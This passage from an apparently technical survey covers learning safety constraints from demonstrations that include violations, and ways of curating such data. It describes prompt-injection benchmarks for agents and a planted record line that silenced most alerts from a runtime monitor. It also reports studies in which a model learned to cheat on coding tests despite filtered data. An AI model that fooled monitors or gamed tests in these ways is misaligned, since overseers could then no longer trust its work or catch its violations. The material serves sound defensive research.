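VICRL, the variational method in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimates a probability distribution for the feasibility of each action in each state. This is a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and a neural network supplies its two parameters. During training, the agent has to satisfy constraints sampled from the distribution, which tends to make it cautious. With the benchmark's standard demonstrations, VICRL's policies broke the constraint less often than those of MECL, the single-constraint method,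 in six of seven tasks. In some tasks they still broke it often, including in 59% of runs for a simulated swimmer.

CA-ICRL (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*) lets the user choose how cautious to be by setting a confidence level $\lambda$. The method aims to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability $\lambda$. It also uses a Beta distribution, but replaces the average feasibility with a low value that the true feasibility should exceed with probability $\lambda$.

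A simplified version shows how this works. The parameters of a Beta distribution, each minus one, act as counts of the evidence that a trajectory is safe and the evidence that it is unsafe. CA-ICRL's network compares a trajectory with every demonstration and adds a fraction to each count. Suppose instead that each of $n$ similar demonstrations adds exactly 1 to the "safe" count and nothing to the other. The cautious estimate is then

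$$\phi^{*}=(1-\lambda)^{1/(n+1)}.$$

At a confidence level of 90%, it rises as follows:

| Similar demonstrations | Average feasibility | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 29 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

With few demonstrations, the cautious estimate is much lower than the average, and the gap shrinks as more are added. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the demonstrations were safe, so if 29 drivers ran the same red light, the learner would become as confident about running it as about stopping.

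Subramanian and colleagues define their uncertainty as the kind that comes from limited data, and they list the assumption of infallible experts as a limitation of their work. Their training data for the simulated robots contained only trajectories that obeyed the constraint. The method did well under those conditions. At a confidence level of 70%, violation rates fell below 30% for four of the five robots. The exception was a pendulum that all the methods struggled to control. Raising the confidence level reduced both violations and reward.

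CA-ICRL also lets the user check whether there are enough demonstrations. With too few, the cautious constraint is so strict that the agent earns little reward, and the user should collect more until the reward reaches a chosen level. Contaminated data could defeat this check by raising the reward to that level sooner, since demonstrations that violate the rule loosen the constraint, and an agent allowed to break the rule often earns more.

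The benchmark's experiment with violating demonstrations supports this distinction, since MECL coped better with them than VICRL did.

A learner could account for bad data by assuming that each demonstrator ignores the constraint with some small probability. In the two-route model with $\beta=1$, suppose 5% of demonstrators ignore the ban on the shortcut and choose by reward alone. The shortcut then has a probability of $0.05\times0.881=0.044$ under the ban instead of zero, so a single demonstration of it no longer rules out the ban. If 49 of 50 demonstrations take the detour and one takes the shortcut, the log-likelihood is still about 99 higher with the ban than without it. The ban remains the better explanation until about 41% of demonstrations take the shortcut. This protection depends on knowing the demonstrators' reward, as all such calculations do, and on violations being individual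 lapses rather than a habit most demonstrators share.

### How much bad data any learner can survive

Learning theory gives limits that don't depend on a particular program. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied random label errors in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). In their model, someone flips each label independently with the same probability $r$, which must be below one half. The learner chooses from a finite list of $N$ rules that includes the true one, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. To get a rule with an error of at most $e$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

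$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{e^{2}(1-2r)^{2}}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

labelled traces. The factor $1/(1-2r)^2$ is the price of the noise. The true rule disagrees with a share $r$ of the labels. A rule that is wrong on a share $e$ of the traces disagrees with $r(1-e)$ of the labels where it is right and $(1-r)e$ where it is wrong, which adds up to $r+e(1-2r)$. The gap between the two rules is therefore $e(1-2r)$, and the number of traces needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse of its square.

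For example, if 20% of the labels are wrong, the true rule disagrees with 20% of them, and a rule with an error of 5% disagrees with 23%. With enough data, a learner that picks the best fit will tell them apart. A learner that accepts the first rule under a threshold of 25% would accept either. The cost of noise stays moderate until the error rate approaches one half:

| Share of wrong labels | Data needed, compared with correct labels |
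|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

These figures are encouraging, but they rest on assumptions that violating demonstrations seldom meet. The formula assumes that flips are independent and equally likely for every trace, whereas violations cluster. In the earlier AutoSpec example, users wrongly approved three of five draft deletions, so the error rate was 60% for draft deletions but only 3% over all 100 runs. More runs with the same pattern of errors would only strengthen the wrong exception. The formula also assumes that the training traces resemble the situations in which the agent will work, and that the learner can find the best-fitting rule, which may take too long for LTL.

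Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed a much harsher case in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). With probability $\beta$, an adversary replaces a training example with any trace and any label. The adversary may know the true rule and how the learner works. Kearns and Li proved that, for practically any set of rules worth learning, no learner can guarantee an error below $e$ unless

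$$\beta<\frac{e}{1+e}.$$

If the agent's rule may be wrong in 5% of cases, the adversary must control less than $0.05/1.05$, or about 4.8%, of the examples.

The office agent shows why. Suppose two possible rules differ only on whether the agent may delete a draft without a backup, and 5% of genuine runs contain such a deletion. In a dataset of 1,050 runs, 1,000 are genuine, and about 50 of those contain the deletion, correctly labeled. An adversary supplies the other 50 runs, all with similar deletions and the opposite label. Among the runs with these deletions, the learner sees about 50 marked safe and 50 marked unsafe. It would see the same split if the other rule were true, so it can only guess. Ten times as much data with the same share of bad runs would give about 500 on each side, and the learner would still have to guess.

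This limit only shows when learning is impossible, so staying below it doesn't guarantee success. It is also stricter than it looks for rare dangers, because a rule with an average error of 5% could make all of its errors by allowing deletions without a backup. Reducing the error to 0.1% would require that the adversary control less than about 0.1% of the examples.

The result assumes that the learner cannot tell genuine examples from planted ones and must cope with every possible distribution of traces. A company that knows which runs came from a trusted source, or already knows part of the rule, has information that the result does not account for.

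### Safety properties that the learner may not change

One way to use such knowledge is to fix part of the specification before learning starts. *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2021) does this for robots. Its program learns a probabilistic automaton for a task from demonstrations, while the user supplies a safety property that the automaton may never violate.

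Like the method of Cho and colleagues, the program combines the demonstrations into a tree and then merges points in it. Here, it merges points that seem to have similar continuations. Merging lets the automaton accept new traces, some of which may be unsafe. To prevent this, the program turns the safety property into a second automaton, records which state of that automaton each point has reached, and merges two points only if they have reached the same state.

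For the office agent, a fixed backup rule would have two safety states, "no backup yet" and "backup exists". Reading a file before the backup and reading it afterwards would then remain separate points in the automaton, so it would reject "list, read, delete", which the automaton built by Cho and colleagues' method accepts.

Watanabe and colleagues tested the idea in a grid with lava, water, a carpet and charging stations. A robot had to reach a charging station, stay out of lava, and dry off after touching water before it charged. The program learned from five demonstrations. When it merged states aggressively without a built-in safety property, it learned only that the robot should reach a charging station. With the property built in, the automaton kept the requirement to dry off.

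They also tried learning first and removing unsafe behaviour afterwards. That automaton was safe too, but it had 13 states, compared with 5 for the one learned with the property enforced throughout. Removing transitions also distorted the probabilities of those that remained. The average error in whole-trace probabilities was $1.65\times10^{-3}$ with removal at the end, about 22 times the $7.42\times10^{-5}$ with enforcement from the start.

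The proof of safety assumes that no demonstration breaks the fixed property. This is easier to ensure than the usual purity assumption, because the user has the property in writing and can check every demonstration against it. The method adds no protection against demonstrations that break rules outside the property. If an engineer includes the backup rule in the property but forgets about confidential files, a run that emails a confidential contract to a stranger still enters the automaton as acceptable behaviour.

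The probabilities give some protection against rare bad demonstrations, because the robot's planner picks the most probable way to complete the task. In a test with a robot arm, one of nine demonstrations took three times as many actions as the best ones, and the arm still learned the fast method. But a rare path stays in the automaton, and the planner may use it when the usual one is blocked. In another test, Watanabe and colleagues moved a school of fish into an underwater robot's way, and the robot switched to a less common order of visiting its targets. The switch was correct in that test, but if the rare path were unsafe, the planner could choose it too.

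### Traces labelled unsafe

A company that can't write down a safety property may still have some traces that it knows are bad. For example, police records list drivers who ran red lights, and users report harmful chatbot replies. Two recent methods combine a small set of such traces with a large unlabeled set. Both methods allow violations in the large set, so they don't need the purity assumption.

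Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, in *SafeMIL*, used 50 trajectories labelled unsafe and 200 unlabelled ones. They wanted to train a network that gives a higher cost to unsafe steps, but comparing one labelled trajectory with one unlabelled trajectory is unreliable. If 70% of the unlabelled trajectories are unsafe, that comparison usually involves two unsafe ones. SafeMIL therefore compares groups, which the paper calls bags. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, a bag of $K$ contains at least one safe trajectory with probability

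$$1-(1-\alpha)^{K}.$$

With $\alpha=0.3$ and $K=10$, this is about 97%. The program trains the network to give the labelled bag a higher average cost than the unlabelled one. It then trains a policy to imitate the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high predicted cost.

On six simulated tasks, the median safety score was 3.7 times better than that of the best comparison method. The argument for bags assumes that all unsafe trajectories have similar costs. Suppose the labelled unsafe trajectories each have a cost of 50, and a bag from the unlabelled set contains one safe trajectory with a cost of 0 and nine unsafe ones with a cost of 200 each. The bag's true average cost is 180, so training the network to score it below 50 would make the network's estimate wrong.

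*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows trajectories with any level of cost in the unlabelled set, and requires only that the labelled trajectories be more costly on average than the unlabelled ones. It learns a cost for each step from pairs of short segments, one from each set, and estimates the total cost that will follow an action. Its policy imitates the unlabelled data, with a penalty for choosing actions that have a high predicted cost.

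Across the six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times safer than the best comparison method, without a large loss of reward. Its policies were nearly as safe as those of a learner that had seen the true costs and rewards, even though some of the unlabelled data was very unsafe. For the simulated swimmer, the unlabelled trajectories had an average cost of 110, compared with 155 for those labelled unsafe.

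The learned costs matched the true total costs well in three tasks and only partly in the other three. In two navigation tasks, the agent was safe but earned less reward than when Burnwal and colleagues gave OSIL the true costs, so the learned constraint was probably too strict.

In one navigation task, OSIL performed worse as the researchers reduced the number of labelled trajectories from 50 to 5. It also performed worse when they introduced bad labels by replacing 10%, 20% or 50% of the labelled trajectories with ones from the unlabelled set. With 20% replaced, it still did better than the comparison methods.

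Poor coverage did more damage than moderate label noise. In a further test on two navigation tasks, the labelled set mixed high-cost trajectories with others that merely earned little reward. This left few examples of the dangerous behaviour, and neither OSIL nor any comparison method learned a safe policy. An office agent could fail in the same way if all 50 rejected runs involved deletions and none involved sending confidential files to outsiders. The cost model would have no examples from which to learn to penalise such messages, and the agent would learn to copy them if they appeared in the unlabelled runs.

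## Checking and curating demonstrations before learning

SafeMIL and OSIL can learn only about dangers that someone has already labelled, so someone has to find the unsafe traces first. This is part of curation, which means selecting, labelling, correcting, weighting or removing traces before learning. Curation starts with a circular problem, because a reviewer seems to need the rule the company hoped to learn, that a deletion requires an earlier backup, to see that "list, read, delete" doesn't belong among the safe office runs.

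A trial rule doesn't remove the circularity on its own. In the earlier example, one wrong approval of "list, read, delete" led the learner to return "no deletion at the second step". If the company screens new runs with this rule, it discards safe runs that begin with "back up, delete" and keeps further copies of the violation. The next round of learning will confirm the rule because the company has removed the runs that contradicted it.

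Curation therefore needs information from outside the rule being learned. A company may know where a trace came from, already have other rules, or employ people who can recognise danger. Otherwise, it can look for statistical signs that a trace is unreliable.

### What the log has to contain

A company can prefer some traces without knowing the rule, such as runs that an experienced employee supervised or deletions that a user explicitly approved. This works only if the log holds that information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* examined three public collections of agent runs. AgentDojo tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in emails and other content, STAC contains chains of harmless-looking calls that end in harm, and R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe:

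| Information in the record | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Time of each event | None | None | None |
| State before and after | None | None | None |

Better logging alone would not have produced the approvals. In all 6,899 AgentDojo runs, the user sends one message at the start and cannot answer a proposal later. In STAC, a loose keyword search of the users' messages found approvals in 70 of 483 chains instead of 6, but only 3 came before the harmful step. By contrast, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench requires agents to ask before they change anything, and the user gives permission before the change in 52.5% of its 1,980 runs.

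The researchers propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source of the data, approval, session, state before, state after, and whether the data came from a trusted system. For the office agent, the state before a deletion would show whether a backup existed, and the approval field would link a user's "yes" to a specific file. These facts are easy to record while the agent runs but often impossible to reconstruct later.

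Even a complete record of who produced each demonstration doesn't establish whether the behavior was safe. Experienced employees also take shortcuts, and users approve deletions in haste. Keeping only runs from the most trusted people may also remove situations those people never handle.

### Replaying runs against known rules

A company that lacks one rule can usually check old runs against others it already has. The same researchers checked runs against five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. Their program reduced each run to the relevant events, and MonPoly, an existing tool for checking rules about order and time, searched for violations. In one STAC chain, the agent searched a database, read a record, asked for confirmation and deleted the record.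 MonPoly raised no alert because the approval came before the deletion.

On AgentDojo, MonPoly raised alerts on 70.1% of successful attacks but also on 29.3% of 123 ordinary runs. The runs had no recorded approvals, so every risky action looked like a violation, and a keyword search would have done equally well. The researchers consider these alerts suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking actions automatically. The alerts are also unsuitable for deleting training data automatically. In the banking tasks, 79.2% of ordinary runs triggered an alert, so removing those runs would leave the learner with few examples of legitimate payments.

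A more specific rule did better where the log supported it. The researchers replaced "payments need approval" with "payments may go only to someone who already appears in the account data". The share of ordinary banking runs that triggered the payment rule fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The comparison on ordinary runs used only 25 runs, but in a larger set of 700, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

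Replay also depends on translating the log correctly. At first, the program counted some Slack tools as approvals because "Slack" contains "ack", short for "acknowledge". A mistranslated rule can also go unnoticed, because the replay would still run without an error message.

Replay finds only violations of the rules it checks. If the company replays its runs against a ban on emailing confidential files, it won't find a deletion without a backup. But if replay shows that one supervisor's runs break several known rules, the company has a good reason to inspect that supervisor's other runs first.

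### Letting people judge groups of traces

People can often recognise an unsafe run without being able to state the rule it breaks, but they can't inspect every run in a large log. In the X11 experiment described earlier, Ammons and colleagues had the expert inspect only the traces that did not fit a draft rule. This saved only 4 of 16 inspections, although the savings grew as the rule improved. The draft had wrongly rejected five of the first six traces accepted after the initial one, but only one of the next four. A draft rule that is too permissive, however, lets in violations that no one has inspected.

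Ammons, Mandelin and colleagues (2003), in *Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis*, present a tool called Cable that lets an expert judge many traces at once. It works in four steps:

1. Run every trace through a simple automaton and note which transitions it uses.
2. Group traces that have transitions in common. Large groups share few transitions, and the smaller groups inside them share more.
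3. Show the expert a small automaton that summarises a group.
4. If the whole group is good or bad, the expert labels it with one command. If it is mixed, the expert opens the smaller groups inside it.

The choice of automaton determines which differences the expert can see. If the automaton records only which events occurred, "list, back up, delete" and "list, delete, back up" end up in the same group. *Strauss* (Ammons, 2003), a dissertation that describes Cable in more detail, includes a template that separates the events before a chosen event from those after it. With deletion as the chosen event, the two runs fall into different groups. The expert has to suspect that deletions matter, but doesn't need to know about backups.

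The expert can also use several "good" labels and have the program learn a separate rule from the demonstrations under each label. For the office agent, this would separate deletions of temporary files from other deletions. A learner trained on both together might infer that any file can be deleted without a backup.

Ammons and colleagues tested Cable on 17 rules mined from X11 programs. On average, it needed less than a third as many decisions as inspecting each distinct trace, and for one rule it needed 28 instead of 224. The corrected rules exposed 61 bugs. But Cable was slower in 7 of the 11 reviews that Mandelin timed, mostly because the summary of a large group of traces could be harder to understand than the individual traces. These rules were short, which favoured individual inspection, so Cable might save more time on long agent runs.

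Some groups mix correct and incorrect traces that the automaton can't separate. Ammons gives the example of a routine that a program must call an even number of times. An automaton with one state and one transition puts all such traces in the same group, whether the number of calls is odd or even. The expert then has to choose a better automaton or inspect the traces one by one.

### Giving reliable sources more weight

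People who can't judge a demonstrated behaviour directly may still be able to judge its source. Le Goues and Weimer, in *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining* (2012), tried this on 12 Java programs with more than 1.5 million lines of code. They looked for rules of the form "after $a$, the program must do $b$", such as closing a file after opening it. Their program scored each trace by the quality of the code behind it, using measures such as how recently the code had changed, how much of the project its last author had written, and how readable it was. The history of changes was the most informative measure.

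They then sorted the traces by score and gave different portions to an existing rule miner. The miner found 86 true rules when given all the traces. It found all 86 from the best 45% of traces, but only 58 from a random 45%. The best quarter yielded 65% of the rules, a random quarter 43%, and the worst quarter 2%.

This is good evidence that a smaller, cleaner dataset can be better than a random one of the same size. But it probably overstates the benefit for a new project, because Le Goues and Weimer set the weights using rules that people had already classified as true or false in the same programs. The best traces also did little to prevent accidental rules. On average, 85% of the rules mined from them were false, compared with 89% for random traces.

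A stricter miner based on the same quality measures produced only one false rule, which shows a weakness of the method. The rule required a program to commit every database transaction it began, but a program may also cancel a transaction. Good code usually commits, and the miner turned this common practice into a requirement. Similarly, if the best office supervisors always list a folder before reading a file, giving their runs more weight would strengthen the accidental rule "list first".

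### Voting among models from different periods

Bad traces often cluster in time, which makes a fixed tolerance threshold unreliable but can also make them easier to find. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons* (2008), used this to clean training data for programs that detect unusual network traffic. They divided about 500 hours of traffic into slices, with three to five hours working well, and trained a separate model of normal traffic on each. Every model then judged every packet, a small unit of network data. In the simplest version, the score of packet $x$ is the share of the $N$ models that find it abnormal:

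$$\text{score}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(x).$$

$L_i(x)$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies the packet as abnormal and 0 otherwise. The program removes packets with a score above a threshold $V$ and trains the final detector on the rest. An attack that lasts a few hours corrupts only the models trained on those hours, and the votes of the other models remove its packets. With this cleaning step, the average detection rate rose fivefold.

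Suppose the office company trains one model on each of 50 weeks of runs and sets $V$ to 0.6. If the agent deleted files without a backup in only 5 of those weeks, the other 45 models classify the behaviour as abnormal, so it scores 0.9 and the program removes it. If the agent did so in 25 weeks, the score is 0.5 and the violation stays. A safe quarterly clean-up that happened in 4 weeks scores 0.92, so the program also removes it.

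Cretu and colleagues also want to remove rare harmless traffic, because their detector learns little about normal use from it. They can also send suspicious packets to a slower but more accurate check instead of blocking them. For a safety rule, though, rare harmless cases may be legitimate exceptions.

For attacks that last through most of the data, one proposal is for several sites to exchange their models of abnormal traffic, because behavior that looks normal at one site may look abnormal at another. This would help less with copies of one language model that have the same instructions, since Vaid found that such copies can break a rule without any contact with each other.

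### Measuring the influence of a demonstration

A different approach estimates how each demonstration affects the finished agent. *CUPID* (2025) does this for robots that learn by imitation. The developers train a policy on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task many times, and record how well each attempt goes. The program then estimates how the average reward would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. The usual approximation for such an influence score is

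$$I(\tau)\approx-\nabla_\theta J^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\tau).$$

Here $\ell(\tau)$ is the training loss on demonstration $\tau$, $J$ is the policy's average reward, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Extra weight on $\tau$ would move the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\tau)$. Multiplying this vector by $\nabla_\theta J$ shows whether that movement raises or lowers the reward. With this formula, the developers don't have to retrain the policy once for every demonstration.

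Developers can use the scores to remove harmful demonstrations or choose among new ones. On simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, selected this way, matched the state of the art. *CUPID* also includes tests on a real Franka robot arm.

The score is only as good a guide to safety as the reward it uses. If a dangerous shortcut helps the robot finish the task, demonstrations of it get high scores. A penalty for unsafe behaviour would correct this, but someone would have to recognise the unsafe behaviour first, which is the original problem.

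An LTL formula has no adjustable parameters $\theta$, so this calculation doesn't apply to it directly. A developer could instead remove each trace in turn and see whether the learned formula changes. Among the five correctly labelled office runs, removing "list, read, delete" changes the result from a formula that mentions backups to "not next $d$". The most influential run is one of the most valuable, so high influence is a reason to check a trace carefully, not to delete it. A trace with low influence may still be a violation, because if the data contain two copies of it, removing one doesn't change the formula.

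### How much a sample and a filter can achieve

Suppose the company has 10,000 runs labelled safe, and a reviewer inspects 300 of them at random and finds no violations. If a share $\rho$ of all runs were unsafe, the chance of this result would be about

$$(1-\rho)^{300}.$$

If the unsafe share is $\rho=1\%$, the chance that the reviewer's random sample contains no unsafe runs is about 5%. A reviewer who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the unsafe share is below about 1%. In a dataset of 10,000 runs, that still allows about 100 unsafe runs, and just one can make an exact learner discard its rule. To rule out a single unsafe run with the same confidence, the reviewer would have to inspect 9,500 of the 10,000.

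The result also depends on how the reviewer chooses and judges the runs. If 4,000 of the 10,000 runs contain a deletion, the four cases compare as follows:

| How the reviewer inspects 300 runs and finds no violation | Unsafe runs that could remain |
|---|---|
| Random runs, and the reviewer recognises every violation | About 100 |
| Random runs, but the reviewer misses half of all violations | About 200 |
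| 30 random batches of ten, each entirely safe or entirely unsafe | About 950 |
| Random runs from the 4,000 with a deletion | About 40 |

The last row counts only violations of the backup rule, which can occur only in runs with a deletion. Inspecting only those runs gives a tighter limit for the same work. The third row shows why a reviewer shouldn't save time by checking whole afternoons of runs together.

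Now suppose that 100 runs really are unsafe, and the company has a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of safe runs. That sounds accurate, but safe runs are so common that most of the flagged ones are safe:

| | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Safe runs | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

The contamination rate falls from 1% to about 0.1%. This helps a learner that tolerates some errors, but a learner that must fit every demonstration still has to fit the ten remaining violations.

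Losing the 495 safe runs may matter more if they are the borderline cases that determine the rule's boundary. A filter that flags deletions without a backup would remove every run that deletes a temporary file, and a learner biased toward tight rules could then forbid such deletions. A filter that flags large deletions might remove the runs in which the agent backed up a folder before emptying it, although these are among the best evidence that a backup makes deletion acceptable.

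If a person reviewed the 585 flagged runs instead of deleting them, the company could restore the 495 safe ones and label the other 90 unsafe. About one flagged run in 6.5 is a violation, compared with one in 100 in the whole dataset. The labelled violations would also be useful as negative traces.

### Asking about the runs on which rules disagree

A trial rule is a poor filter, but when two trial rules disagree about a run, a person can judge that run. Roy and Huang built a learner that works this way. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. At one point the leading candidate required only that a delivery follow every pickup. The learner showed a simulated user the run "pick up, pick up, deliver", and the user rejected it, which eliminated that candidate. The learner found the right rule after 16 labels with a hint, or 20 without one. In larger tests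 it started with as many as 5.1 million candidates.

The method avoids this circularity because the person judges a run and never has to state the rule. But Roy and Huang assume that the person's answers are always right. If a person has a 95% chance of answering each of 16 questions correctly, the chance of at least one mistake is 56%. If three people make their mistakes independently, taking the majority answer cuts this to about 11%, but it requires 48 answers.

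The learner also treats existing labels as correct. In the office example, it would discard the backup rule as soon as it processed the approved run "list, read, delete". To find bad labels, a company would need a version that also keeps rules contradicted by one or two labels. It could then compare "no deletion at the second step", which fits every label, with the backup rule, which fits all but one. The two rules disagree about "list, read, delete", so the program would flag that run for a person to review again. The review would help only if the first approval was a one-off mistake, since someone who routinely approves such runs would likely approve it again.

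### Planting known violations

The company can test its whole curation process by planting violations. An engineer copies some safe runs, removes the backup step or moves it after the deletion, labels the altered runs safe, and mixes them into the data. The engineer keeps a list of the altered runs so that they can all be removed before learning.

Suppose the process catches 45 of 50 planted runs, along with 90 real violations. If it catches real violations at the same 90% rate, there were about 100 of them and about 10 remain. With only 50 planted runs, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96%, so about 4 to 24 real violations could remain.

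This estimate assumes that planted violations are as easy to find as real ones. Le Goues and Weimer rejected a similar calculation of how many rules a program contains because they could not treat the rules as randomly distributed. Violations cannot be treated that way either. An engineer can plant only the kinds that somebody has thought of, and a process that finds missing backups may overlook emailed contracts.

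Planting can still expose faults that ordinary tests miss. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested an improved payment rule that accepted any payee who appeared in what looked like account data. It added one line, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker, to each of 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged. The alert disappeared in 94% of the runs. A similar line removed 99% of 203 alerts about email recipients.

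They then changed the rules to trust a name only if it came in response to a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked. On the original runs, the new version raised exactly as many alerts as the old one, so nobody could have told which version was sound without the planted lines. An attacker who can forge the lookup, or take over the tool that answers it, would still get through.

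### When filtered data still teach the wrong thing

Two studies from 2025 show that removing every visible violation from a language model's training data may not be enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner gave a model coding problems and a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They discarded every solution that cheated, removed the prompt, and trained the model on the honest solutions. After training, the model cheated more often than before. The researchers think it learned this from the written reasoning behind the honest solutions, which still dwelt on cheating.

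In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues removed even more. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that wasn't a number. A "student" model trained on these sequences named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher trained to behave badly also made some students give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

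These findings apply most directly to agents that imitate curated traces. They apply poorly to a program that learns an LTL formula, because it reads only the propositions in its vocabulary and returns the same formula for the same events and labels, whichever model produced the runs. The neural constraints in ICRL are an intermediate case. They are trained networks, but they usually don't start from the demonstrator's parameters, so the shared-base-model explanation gives little reason to expect them to pick up hidden preferences. This is an inference from how the effect works, not an experimental result. When a language model writes the rules, as in Gallego's EPO-Safe, or labels the traces, any bias it has acquired can affect the result.

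Explicit rules can still be too permissive if demonstrations are filtered only by their outcome. Suppose the office agent deleted folders without a backup in 20 runs, and in 2 of them somebody later needed the files. A filter that removes every run with a lost file leaves the other 18, and a learner that has to accept them all will permit deletion without a backup. A reviewer who reads the learned formula may at least notice that it doesn't require a backup.
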